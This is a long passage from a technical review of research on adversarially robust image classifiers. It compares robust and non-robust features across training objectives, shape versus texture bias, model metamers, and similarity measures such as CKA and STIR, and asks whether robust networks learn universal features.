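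Relative usefulness is each accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same objective achieves with the original photographs. A score of 1 means the restricted dataset was as good as the full one. The main measure is the worst score across the four objectives.

| Dataset and features | Supervised | Contrastive | Diffusion | Worst case reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | – | 0.791 | – | 0.791 |
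| CIFAR-10, non-robust | – | 0.433 | – | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.134 |

The last row gives a worst case of 0.134 but a contrastive score of 0.074, which is inconsistent because the worst case can be at most 0.074 by Li and colleagues' definition. Correcting this strengthens their conclusion that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one objective. Robust features kept at least two-thirds of their usefulness under every objective, while non-robust features lost most of theirs under some.

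The obvious weakness is that the non-robust features came from supervised networks, and features chosen because a supervised network relies on them are likely to suit supervised learning. But the robust features also came from a supervised network and carried over well, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The datasets also differ in how far their images could change. Li and colleagues let the robust images change without limit, so their visible content came to match their labels. They kept each non-robust image within 0.5 of its starting photograph, so it still looked like something other than its label. A model trained to fill in patches or remove noise will naturally learn mostly from that visible content. The low scores therefore show that these objectives favour visible features when both kinds are present, but it is less clear that they would ignore fragile features if those were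 the only ones available.

Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained with the other three objectives. On CIFAR-10, features from a contrastive network gave 60% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 19% under supervised learning and 10%, the chance level, under masked-image modelling. Features from the diffusion model also did best under their own objective. Features from masked-image modelling were a partial exception, with 22% under both their own objective and contrastive learning. On the whole, each objective seems to have its own non-robust features, which fits the idea that the objective produces them.

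Attacks similarly transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained on different objectives, even when they shared an architecture. Some attacks did transfer between objectives, though. The standard attack on the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, and a simplified version, which only pushed an image's representation away from its original position, reduced it to 33.2%. Attacking the classification objective directly reduced it to less than 1%.

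Contrastive learning doesn't penalise features for being vulnerable to adversarial attack, but the features it could use were mostly the ones that adversarial training keeps. This matters for universality because whether a feature survives adversarial training may be a fair predictor of whether it survives other changes of objective. The scores describe whole datasets, so they don't show whether this holds for any single feature, such as a curve detector.

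### Features, bugs or both?

Ilyas and colleagues concede that some adversarial examples may not come from useful features, although they titled their paper "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features". Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A network trained on them with shifted labels learned almost nothing about ordinary photographs, so they can't have contained useful features.

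Crawford and colleagues reproduced both results. A network trained on randomly relabelled adversarial images reached 62.0% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy fell to 11.3% when they used Nakkiran's method to make perturbations designed not to affect other networks. They concluded that some adversarial examples exploit non-robust features, while others are bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights.

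They used their transfer score to estimate how common bugs are. The figures below give the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1, which means they had little effect on networks trained from other seeds.

| Attack radius (0-to-255 scale) | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% |

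Very small attacks on standard networks mostly exploit bugs, while larger ones nearly always exploit shared features. In robust networks, this shift happens at a much larger perturbation size. Crawford and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation that alters the shared features. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, it averaged 0.013 for standard networks and 0.051 for robust ones. This is one of the most direct measurements available of adversarial training selecting sturdier features. However, the method treats a feature as belonging to the data only if it recurs across seeds, so it would count a useful feature as a bug if only one network had learned it.

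The same study also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to do well under the worst small change to its weights rather than to the image. It made bugs rarer, but the smallest perturbation that altered shared features stayed at 0.013. This matters for testing universality by changing the objective, because a network trained on a new objective can resist weak attacks better while still relying on features that are just as fragile.

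The other main dispute concerns the robust datasets. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, to test networks trained on these datasets. Accuracy was 18.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Accuracy was 12.4% under an ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. When Li and colleagues built the dataset from a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks and tried all four objectives, accuracy under attack fell as low as 0.2%. They questioned whether robust features exist in real datasets at all, at least in a form that anyone can extract.

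Crawford and colleagues found the same gap but explain it differently. In their replication, under attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy and a network trained on a robust dataset kept 2.0%. Most of the successful attacks on the second network also affected copies trained from other seeds, which suggests shared non-robust features rather than bugs. They then used the second network to generate another dataset by image inversion, and the images looked much more like those from a standard network than those from a robust one. Standard training had evidently reintroduced non-robust features, even though the training images came from a robust network.

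On this account, the failure of robust datasets is little evidence about whether robust features exist. It shows that a set of images does not determine which features a network will learn from it. Consistent with this, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that robust and non-robust features are entangled. If a robust feature is partly built from fragile ones, a standard network can use the fragile components on their own. The failure also supports treating adversarial training as a change of objective, not of dataset.

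A rival account traces adversarial examples to the overlap between features in superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think this overlap might be the main cause, while *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents it as one sufficient cause among others. The two accounts are compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct 100 artificial features, 30 strong and 70 weak. Under adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, even in settings where they kept all 100 under standard training. The strong features were thirty times larger than the weak ones, so the split was much cleaner than we should expect in photographs.

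### Robust features that disappear late in training

Adversarial training can remove features for reasons other than fragility. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Models tend to learn these features during adversarial training and later lose them, even though the features can be robust.

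To measure how much classes share neurons, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each last-layer neuron contributes to a class's score on attacked images of that class. If two classes draw on the same neurons, their lists of contributions are similar. They then added up these similarities over all pairs of classes. In a CIFAR-10 network trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 8, the total fell from 25.6 when accuracy under attack peaked to 9.0 at the end of training. Over the same period, accuracy under attack on test images fell from 47.8% to 42.5%, while the network kept improving on its training images.

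According to Wei and colleagues, a wheel detector raises the score for "truck" whenever the picture shows a car, so an attacker needs to change the picture less to get it misclassified. Early in training, the detector still helps the network rule out cats and birds. Once the network classifies most of its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. In a simplified model with three classes, Wei and colleagues proved that training gives shared features no weight above a certain attack radius, although some weight on them would always improve classification under attack. In their experiments at a radius of 2, the shared features hardly declined.

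A feature's absence from a robust network does not prove that the feature is fragile, because the network may have learned a robust feature and then stopped using it. Researchers can check for this by examining the network at its peak accuracy under attack as well as at the end of training. They should also examine the representation, because Wei and colleagues' measure combines a neuron's activation with the weight that the final classification step gives it. A network with a low score on this measure might still detect wheels well but not use them to classify the object.

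## What robust networks respond to: shape, texture and human perception

Adversarial training discards fragile features, but this doesn't show what the remaining features detect. Some researchers have altered images to test whether a network classifies objects by shape or surface texture. Others have generated images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph and asked people whether they can recognise them. Early results suggested that robust networks respond to images much as people do, but later work suggests this is only partly true.

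### Cue-conflict images

A cue-conflict image has the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues introduced these images in 2019 and made them with style transfer, in which a neural network repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. A classifier's answer, "cat" or "elephant", shows whether it relied on shape or texture. People mostly relied on shape, while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly relied on texture.

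The shape score, often called shape bias, is a simple ratio, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, write as

$$\text{shape score}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two numbers count the images on which the network gave the shape's class and the texture's class. Any other answer drops out. If a network answers 200 images by shape, 600 by texture and 400 with some unrelated class, its score is 200/800, or 25%.

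Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared standard and robust versions of three architectures. They trained the robust networks with an ℓ2 radius of 3 and tested all six on 1,200 cue-conflict images from 16 classes. The robust networks classified images by shape 67% of the time on average, compared with 25% for the standard networks.

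They also altered ordinary photographs, using only those that both versions of an architecture classified correctly. Some alterations removed texture by reducing the object to a silhouette, converting the photograph to pure black and white, or repainting it in a random style. Another removed shape by cutting the photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. The table gives the shape scores and then the accuracy on each kind of altered photograph, all in per cent.

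| Test | AlexNet standard | AlexNet robust | GoogLeNet standard | GoogLeNet robust | ResNet-50 standard | ResNet-50 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape score | 26.4 | 65.3 | 25.1 | 65.6 | 22.2 | 70.4 |
| Silhouettes | 7.7 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 22.3 |
| Black and white | 20.1 | 35.3 | 43.5 | 44.6 | 17.0 | 53.9 |
| Random style | 6.3 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 10.7 | 15.6 |
| Shuffled squares | 34.6 | 16.9 | 49.7 | 31.2 | 58.0 | 34.5 |

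The robust networks did better in eight of the nine comparisons without texture, and worse in all three without shape. This fits the shape scores, although the gains without texture ranged from about 1 to 37 percentage points. Even the best robust network recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes.

### Smoother and simpler units

Chen and colleagues then examined the networks' filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. They measured total variation, which is how much neighbouring weights in a filter differ. It was lower in the robust network than in the standard one for AlexNet (64 versus 110) and GoogLeNet (23 versus 37), so their robust filters were smoother, but it was slightly higher for ResNet-50 (20 versus 18). When they added random noise to photographs, the first layer of the robust AlexNet filtered most of it out, while the standard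 AlexNet let it through.

Network Dissection is a method for finding out what a network's units detect. It compares the image regions that activate a unit with regions that people have outlined and named, then gives the unit the best-fitting of about 1,400 names for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. By this measure, the robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. In AlexNet, adversarial training removed 30 dog detectors and added 40 sky detectors. Units in the robust AlexNet also responded to fewer concepts, 22 on average instead of 26.

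Networks that follow shape have more texture detectors, which seems odd. Chen and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and counted how many cue-conflict images the network then labelled differently. One AlexNet unit, which Network Dissection had labelled a "spiralled" texture detector, responded to circular patterns such as clocks and car wheels. Switching it off changed 18 answers that had followed shape and 22 that had followed texture, so a unit labelled as a texture detector can also help a network recognise shapes. In the robust AlexNet, the texture detectors mattered about equally for both kinds of answer.

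Adversarial training and training on randomly restyled photographs make texture unreliable in quite different ways, but both shifted networks toward simpler units. A ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on restyled photographs had a shape score of 81%, with more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than a standard network. After further training on ordinary photographs, it followed texture 80% of the time and regained object detectors.

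### Does choosing shape mean using shape features?

A shape score is a ratio, so it can rise because a network got worse at recognising texture. Kim and colleagues compare a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures with one that recognises 80% and 20%. Both score 80%, although the second recognises ten times as many of each.

This can't fully explain Chen and colleagues' result, because their robust networks gave more shape answers as well as fewer texture answers. Each network followed one of the two cues on between 669 and 877 images. A standard AlexNet with a shape score of 26.4% therefore followed shape on at most about 230 images, while a robust AlexNet with a score of 65.3% did so on at least about 440.

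But shape and texture compete within each image, so a network can give more shape answers without having better shape detectors. If a short-sighted person takes off their glasses and looks at a cat made of elephant skin, the wrinkles disappear but the outline remains, so they say "cat" without having become any better at recognising cats.

Smooth filters could have the same effect. Broad regions of light and dark in an image have low spatial frequencies, while fine patterns have high ones. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels removes a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, but barely changes a large dark shape on a pale background. Adversarial training pushes networks toward such filters because fine patterns in photographs often have low contrast, and a small perturbation can cancel or reverse them. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) treats a bias toward low frequencies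 as a side effect of adversarial training that researchers had overlooked in earlier defences.

Some evidence also links frequency directly to shape scores. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) examines which band of frequencies people and networks use to recognise objects. According to a summary in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), people use a band one octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest), and networks use a considerably wider one. The properties of a network's band correlated strongly with its shape score and, among adversarially trained networks, with robustness. These correlations don't prove that a change in frequency preference causes the higher shape scores.

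*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) presents a better test, which requires a network to recognise how the parts of an object fit together. Each pair of images uses the same 16 square patches, arranged to form two different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit only if it names both correctly, which would happen about 1% of the time by guessing among the nine categories. Blurring away the texture doesn't help, because both images contain the same patches.

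Among adversarially trained networks, the shape score rose with the perturbation radius, but the anagram score did not. The anagram test can detect large differences between networks. Of two vision transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy, the one trained only on class labels scored 24% and the one trained to match images with text scored 78%. Adversarial training therefore seems to make outlines more influential without making a network better at recognising how parts are arranged. The results on shuffled photographs fit this too, because if a robust network has filtered out most of the texture, it has less left to recognise in each square.

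A standard network can have shape features even if its shape score is low. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that earlier studies found shape information in the middle layers of networks whose final classifications followed texture. This matters for universality because a standard and a robust network could contain the same outline detector and still classify the same image differently, if texture outweighs the outline in only one of them.

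### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that cue-conflict images are a poor test even of standard networks. The texture in these images often includes colour and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. A network can also classify such an image by the more conspicuous cue, even if it hardly needs that cue to classify ordinary photographs.

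Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. Smoothing away fine texture left a standard ResNet-50 with 80% of its accuracy. Shuffling the squares of a 3×3 grid, which disrupts the overall shape, left it with 83%, but shuffling a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, left it with only 28%. The 20 people who took the same test kept 98%, 97% and 76% of their accuracy, respectively. Burgert and colleagues concluded that standard networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture.

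Jiang and colleagues disputed this in July 2026, arguing that a 6×6 shuffle may destroy more of the information that identifies an object than smoothing does. To put different alterations on one scale, they described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how much each alteration reduced the separation between categories. When blurring and warping reduced this separation equally, all five standard convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture after all.

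However, the result may have reversed because of the choice of alterations as well as, or instead of, the matching. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smooth warp and used a different blur. At their example settings, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. The ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping.

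Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, studied unaltered photographs and also found that networks rely heavily on texture. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the texture a network most associates with the correct class and photographs with other textures. But the researchers identified the texture in each photograph partly from the network's own output, so a misclassified photograph was more likely to count as having the wrong texture. This could exaggerate the effect.

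These disputes concern how much standard networks depend on each cue. They weaken Chen and colleagues' results with shuffled photographs less, because those results already test robust networks by suppressing a cue. The standard and robust versions of each architecture saw the same shuffled images and had classified all the originals correctly, so unequal damage to the images can't explain the gap between them. The results are reasonable evidence that robust networks depend more than standard ones on the arrangement of an image, even if the disputes about standard networks remain unsettled.

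Kim and colleagues tested robust networks more directly. They found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. People identified the shape in 78% of the images and the texture in 42%. Standard convolutional networks, when allowed to give any ImageNet label, identified the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. Kim and colleagues therefore made separate shape and texture images from 20 categories in which one cue is distinctive, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. People recognised 99% of these shapes and 87% of the textures.

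For each image, they ranked the network's possible labels from most to least likely and calculated a score of one divided by the rank of the correct label. A correct label scores 1 in first place and 1/100 in hundredth place. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score over all the shape images, and texture sensitivity is calculated the same way. The table shows a standard ResNet-50 and five of the 12 robust versions they tested. The last column is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

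| Training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.564 | 0.569 | 49.8% |
| ℓ2 radius 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.550 | 54.9% |
| ℓ2 radius 1 | 0.538 | 0.542 | 49.8% |
| ℓ2 radius 3 | 0.496 | 0.501 | 49.7% |
| ℓ2 radius 5 | 0.432 | 0.506 | 46.0% |
| ℓ∞ radius 8 (0-to-255 scale) | 0.531 | 0.504 | 51.3% |

At an ℓ2 radius of 3, the setting Chen and colleagues used, the robust and standard networks have almost the same shape share. The shape share averages 50.4% across all 12 robust networks, not significantly different from the standard network's (p = 0.489). On the old cue-conflict images, the same 12 networks showed a clear increase in shape preference (p = 0.00005). Texture sensitivity fell in all 12, but shape sensitivity rose in only three, all trained at small radii.

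Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to leave the preference unchanged and counted this result as evidence that their test works, so the result can't also serve as an independent check of that expectation. It also depends on the choice of categories, because the robust networks did differ significantly from the standard one on a set of more ambiguous categories (p = 0.006). When Kim and colleagues ran the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues on these networks, adversarial training changed the preference significantly, but on another benchmark, which fills silhouettes with textures, it did not.

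The figures of 67% and 25% still fairly describe how these networks answer cue-conflict images, but they are weak evidence that adversarial training creates better shape features. A more cautious reading is that it reduces the influence of fine texture, so the networks' answers depend more on outlines. The gains on silhouettes fit this reading, since silhouettes contain only an outline, while Kim and colleagues' shape images keep some detail inside it.

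### Turning representations back into images

Shape and texture are categories that people chose in advance. Image inversion, which Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robust dataset, needs no such categories. It searches for the change *δ* that brings two images' representations as close together as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Here *x*₁ is the starting image, *x*₂ is the target, and *R* is the network's last-layer representation. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) applied this to standard and robust ResNet-50 networks. With the standard network, the result usually still looked like the starting image, although its representation nearly matched the target's. With the robust network, the result came to look like the target.

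The simple task from Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong input and 10,000 weak ones, helps explain why. Shifting every weak input by 0.08 makes an example of one class look like the other to a standard classifier. A robust classifier does not use the weak inputs, so the strong input has to change from 1 to −1, a change 25 times the attack radius. Likewise, many tiny changes to a photograph may be enough to match a standard network's representation, while matching a robust network's requires visible changes.

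Engstrom and colleagues checked this by limiting how far the starting image could change. In the standard network, they could closely match the target's representation with only a small change to the image. In the robust network, they needed a limit far larger than the radius used in training. Adversarial training only requires stable predictions within that small radius, so it didn't guarantee the visible resemblance at much greater distances.

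Inversion also worked when it started from random noise, and when the target belonged to a class absent from the training data. The robust network therefore keeps visual information that it doesn't need for its own labels. Researchers have since used inversion to compare networks, and people can also judge in experiments whether an inverted image resembles its target.

### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network as a photograph does. If the network ignores the same differences that people do, people should be able to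 recognise its metamers.

They made each metamer as follows:

1. Record the network's activations for a photograph at a chosen stage.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Change its pixels step by step until it produces nearly the same activations at that stage.
4. Keep the image only if the match is much closer than between random pairs of photographs, on three different measures, and the network gives it the photograph's label.

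Participants saw each image briefly and then picked one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Twenty-two people took the test with metamers from five standard networks, including AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the visual cortex. People recognised fewer of the metamers from later stages, and their accuracy was near chance for the last stages, while the networks still classified the metamers correctly. Twenty-one people took a second test with networks trained on larger datasets, and late-stage metamers were still mostly unrecognisable. The same happened with networks trained without labels.

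*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which adapts the metamer method to another type of network, reports that adversarial training improved human recognition of metamers more than any other change Feather and colleagues tried. But in every network they tested, including the robust ones, people still found late-stage metamers much harder to recognise than natural images.

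Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network made its metamers easier to recognise without making it more robust to attack. Robustness therefore does not seem to be what makes metamers recognisable, or at least not by itself, and a network can become more human-like in this respect in other ways.

The result from Feather and colleagues most relevant to universality is that people could usually recognise a network's metamers if other networks could. They infer that each network is insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks detect, and that this makes its metamers unrecognisable to them.

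*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tests this idea by matching one image to several networks at once. Late-stage metamers from single networks remained unrecognisable, but those matched to a group could look natural, whether the networks were robust or ordinary convolutional ones. This suggests that standard networks share some features that people also use, but that each network's quirks hide them. Alternatively, switching between networks may keep the search from settling on odd patterns, which might make the images look more natural regardless of which features the networks share.

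### Stretch and squeeze

A metamer has to match the photograph's activations closely, so metamers show only a small part of the variation a network tolerates. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for the most extreme variation using a method called stretch-and-squeeze. The method starts with one output unit, such as the one for "cup", and a reference image that activates it. It then searches for an image that differs as much as possible from the reference at some earlier stage ("stretch") while keeping the unit's activation close to its original level ("squeeze").

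The effect depended on which stage was stretched. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer mostly changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the object's pose or produced several copies of it.

The study compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, and 25 people classified the images into 12 categories. The robust network's images were easier to recognise at every stage, but the gap shrank as the stretching moved to deeper layers, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. People had recognised the images that most strongly activate the robust network's output units about as well as natural photographs, so on that measure alone the network would have seemed almost perfectly aligned with human vision.

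The robust network and people agree fairly well about which changes to the pixels don't matter, but less well about which changes to deeper features don't matter. This is plausible, because adversarial training limits changes to pixels and doesn't directly constrain the deeper features.

Tausani and colleagues generated all their images with a network trained on natural pictures, which makes strange high-frequency patterns less likely. This probably favours the standard network, because a search over raw pixels might have found much less recognisable images for it.

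The drop in recognisability with depth may also depend on the norm used in adversarial training. For a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, recognisability stayed high or rose with depth, but it was measured using other ℓ∞-robust networks, not people. Measurements from robust networks closely tracked human accuracy in the ℓ2 experiments, but they may not do so for a different kind of training.

### What agreement with people adds to a case for universality

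The human visual system has a different architecture from an image classifier, learns from different experience and did not develop by minimising errors on ImageNet. If a feature appeared in both, it would be hard to explain as a quirk of one dataset or training objective. On Schupbach's account, such a comparison is valuable because it removes several rival explanations at once.

However, adversarial training makes this agreement less surprising. Engstrom and colleagues describe it as a way to impose a chosen preference on the features a network learns. Researchers choose perturbations that people barely notice and train the network to ignore them too. Some agreement with people follows from that choice, so it would be poor evidence that the visual world led networks and brains to the same features. Agreement that training did not require, such as the recognisable inversions far outside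 the training radius, is more informative.

Recognition tests also cannot rule out one of the rival explanations, that a feature exists only because of the labels. Participants choose among categories that people invented, so a label-dependent feature like the dog-breed detector could still pass.

A correct answer also does not show which feature produced it. CKA has the same ambiguity, but it is worse here because each image yields only one choice among 12 or 16 options.

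Being recognisable to people and recurring across networks are separate properties of a feature. One robust network might have a clear bow-tie detector that no other network has. The non-robust features of standard networks, by contrast, recur reliably from seed to seed, although people can hardly see the perturbations that reverse them.

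## Whether robust networks resemble one another more than standard networks do

CKA can't establish whether robust networks are unusually similar, because it can give a high score to networks that respond to different features of the same objects. In 2022, two research groups avoided this problem by generating images that separate those features. Both found much closer agreement between robust networks than between standard ones, although one found weaker agreement between networks made robust by different methods.

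### Cat ears and cat tails

Jones illustrates the problem with two imaginary networks, one with a neuron that detects cat ears and the other with a neuron that detects cat tails. Nearly every photograph of a cat shows both, so CKA is close to 1. Adding more photographs wouldn't help, because ears and tails occur together in those too.

Jones and three colleagues solved this in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* by using image inversion, the method with which Ilyas and colleagues built their robust dataset. To compare network A with network B, they did the following:

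1. Choose a target photograph at random, and a starting photograph from a different class.
2. Record A's last-layer activations for the target.
3. Measure how far A's activations for the starting image are from those for the target.
4. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 2,000 times and keep the image with the closest match.
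6. Do the same for many pairs of photographs, pass all the finished images through both networks, and calculate CKA.

They set no practical limit on how far the pixels could change.

Suppose A is the tail network, the target is a cat and the starting image is a toucan. Giving the toucan a cat's tail brings A's activations closer to the target's, but giving it a cat's ears doesn't, because A has no ear detector. The search therefore produces a toucan with a cat's tail, which activates A's tail neuron but not B's ear neuron.

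As an idealised example, suppose there are ten equally common classes and each neuron is either on or off. On ordinary photographs the two neurons always match, so CKA is 1. One in ten inverted images has a cat as its target and gains a tail but no ears. Another one in ten starts as a cat and has some other target, so it loses its tail but keeps its ears. The neurons are never on together, and their correlation is −1/9. CKA, which for single neurons is the square of the correlation, falls to about 0.01. With only two classes, CKA would stay at 1 because every inverted image would have either ears or a tail, but not both. The test therefore needs a varied set of starting images.

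It also needs a local search. Many images match the target's activations, including the target photograph itself, which has both ears and a tail. Gradient descent tends to find a match near the starting image, one that adds only what the network responds to. In an example from *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), inverting a photograph of a fish through two robust networks added the fish's fins and texture to the starting image but left out the dark background.

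Engstrom and colleagues found that with standard networks, the inverted image usually still looks like the starting image. This makes low scores harder to interpret. Suppose two standard networks both detect cat ears, and each also responds to some fragile pattern of its own. A search through one network may match a cat's activations using that network's fragile pattern, without drawing any ears. The other network's ear detector then stays inactive, so the score is low even though both networks detect ears. A low score shows that the networks respond differently to the same changes, but it doesn't show that they have no features in common.

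### Nine architectures on ImageNet

Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. On validation photographs, CKA averaged 0.67 across pairs of standard networks. It was much lower on inverted images, so the agreement on photographs had depended largely on features that occur together.

As adversarial training made an architecture more robust, its similarity scores with every other architecture rose, whether or not the other network was robust. Jones and colleagues therefore proposed the modified universality hypothesis, that robust networks learn similar representations "regardless of exact training conditions (i.e., architecture, random initialization, learning parameters)". Klabunde and colleagues, who quote this wording, retested the hypothesis and found it only partly correct.

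Comparing architectures tests whether robust networks agree because they share a design, but not whether they agree because they share training data or a training objective. All the networks learned from ImageNet. Robust networks trained by the same method also share an objective, just as standard networks do, so their agreement could come from that objective, which the hypothesis doesn't include in its list of conditions.

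Jones and colleagues also found that the similarity between robust and standard networks depends on which network produced the inverted images. They concluded that the two kinds of representation are highly entangled. A score developed independently the same year makes this asymmetry easier to examine.

### STIR

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) compares networks by their invariances, which are changes to an image that leave a network's representation the same. If two networks use the same features, they should have the same invariances.

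Their score, STIR (similarity through inverted representations), takes one network, A, as the reference. For each photograph in a set *X*, a search starts from random noise and finds an image that A represents almost identically. These images form a new set, *X*′. The score then measures whether network B also represents the two sets alike:

$$\mathrm{STIR}(B\mid A)=\mathrm{CKA}\big(B(X),\,B(X')\big)\qquad\text{where } A(X')\approx A(X)$$

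They average this over several sets of images. A score of 1 means that B treats as unchanged everything that A treats as unchanged, at least on the images tested. Swapping A and B measures whether A treats as unchanged what B does, and usually gives a different score.

Jones regards STIR as the same metric as that in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, but the calculations differ. Jones and colleagues compare A's representation with B's, so their score falls if the networks arrange images differently, even if both ignore the same changes. STIR compares B only with itself, which isolates the invariances.

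Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, using an ℓ2 radius of 1 for the robust ones. They calculated each score on 1,000 training photographs and averaged five runs. The table also shows how often the two networks gave the same label to the generated images.

| Images generated from | Tested on | STIR | Same label | CKA, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
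| Standard B | Standard A | 0.605 | 52.1% | 0.967 |
| Standard A | Standard B | 0.562 | 34.7% | 0.967 |
| Robust B | Robust A | 0.934 | 89.1% | 0.937 |
| Robust A | Robust B | 0.939 | 90.1% | 0.937 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.405 | 14.0% | 0.536 |
| Robust | Standard | 0.509 | 55.5% | 0.536 |

The two standard networks are slightly more alike than the two robust ones by CKA, but the robust ones are much more alike by STIR, and the labels support the STIR result. The standard networks represent ordinary photographs almost identically, but when an image and a photograph have indistinguishable representations in one network, their representations in the other are often quite different.

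Some of this agreement between robust networks is expected, because adversarial training teaches both to ignore the same small perturbations. That part isn't evidence of convergence. But a search that starts from random noise begins roughly 20 units away from a CIFAR-10 photograph, compared with a training radius of 1. Training didn't require the networks to agree on images so far from the originals, so a score of 0.93 is some evidence of convergence.

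Nanda and colleagues point out that a network with a constant output would share every invariance of any other network. Any network would also score 1 against a reference network that kept every detail of an image, because the search could only reproduce the original photograph. A high score in one direction could therefore mean that the reference network discards very little or that the other network discards a great deal. The two robust networks score about the same in both directions, which makes either explanation less likely on its own.

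In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) raise the further objection that two networks can share invariances even if the later layers of one couldn't use the other's representation. They similarly object to calculating CKA on inverted images because it ignores how the network later uses its representation. STIR provides evidence about which differences between images a layer preserves, but no direct evidence about how the network uses them.

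### Between a robust and a standard network

The mixed pair scores 0.405 on images from the standard network and 0.509 on images from the robust one. (One sentence in the paper reverses the labels, but the definition and both sets of results are consistent with this direction.) The difference in predictions is larger. The two networks gave the same label to 14% of the images from the standard network, barely above the 10% expected by chance, and to 55.5% of the images from the robust one.

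This would be puzzling if image inversion captured every feature a network uses. Standard networks can use both robust and non-robust features, so images from a standard network should then contain robust features, and a robust network should respond to them.

The toy task of Tsipras and colleagues suggests an explanation. A search through the standard classifier mostly changes the weak inputs, to which the robust classifier gives no weight. A search through the robust classifier has to change the strong input. The standard classifier also gives that input a little weight, so its output moves part of the way. If photographs work similarly, standard networks respond to some of the features robust networks use, but can also reach the same representation without them.

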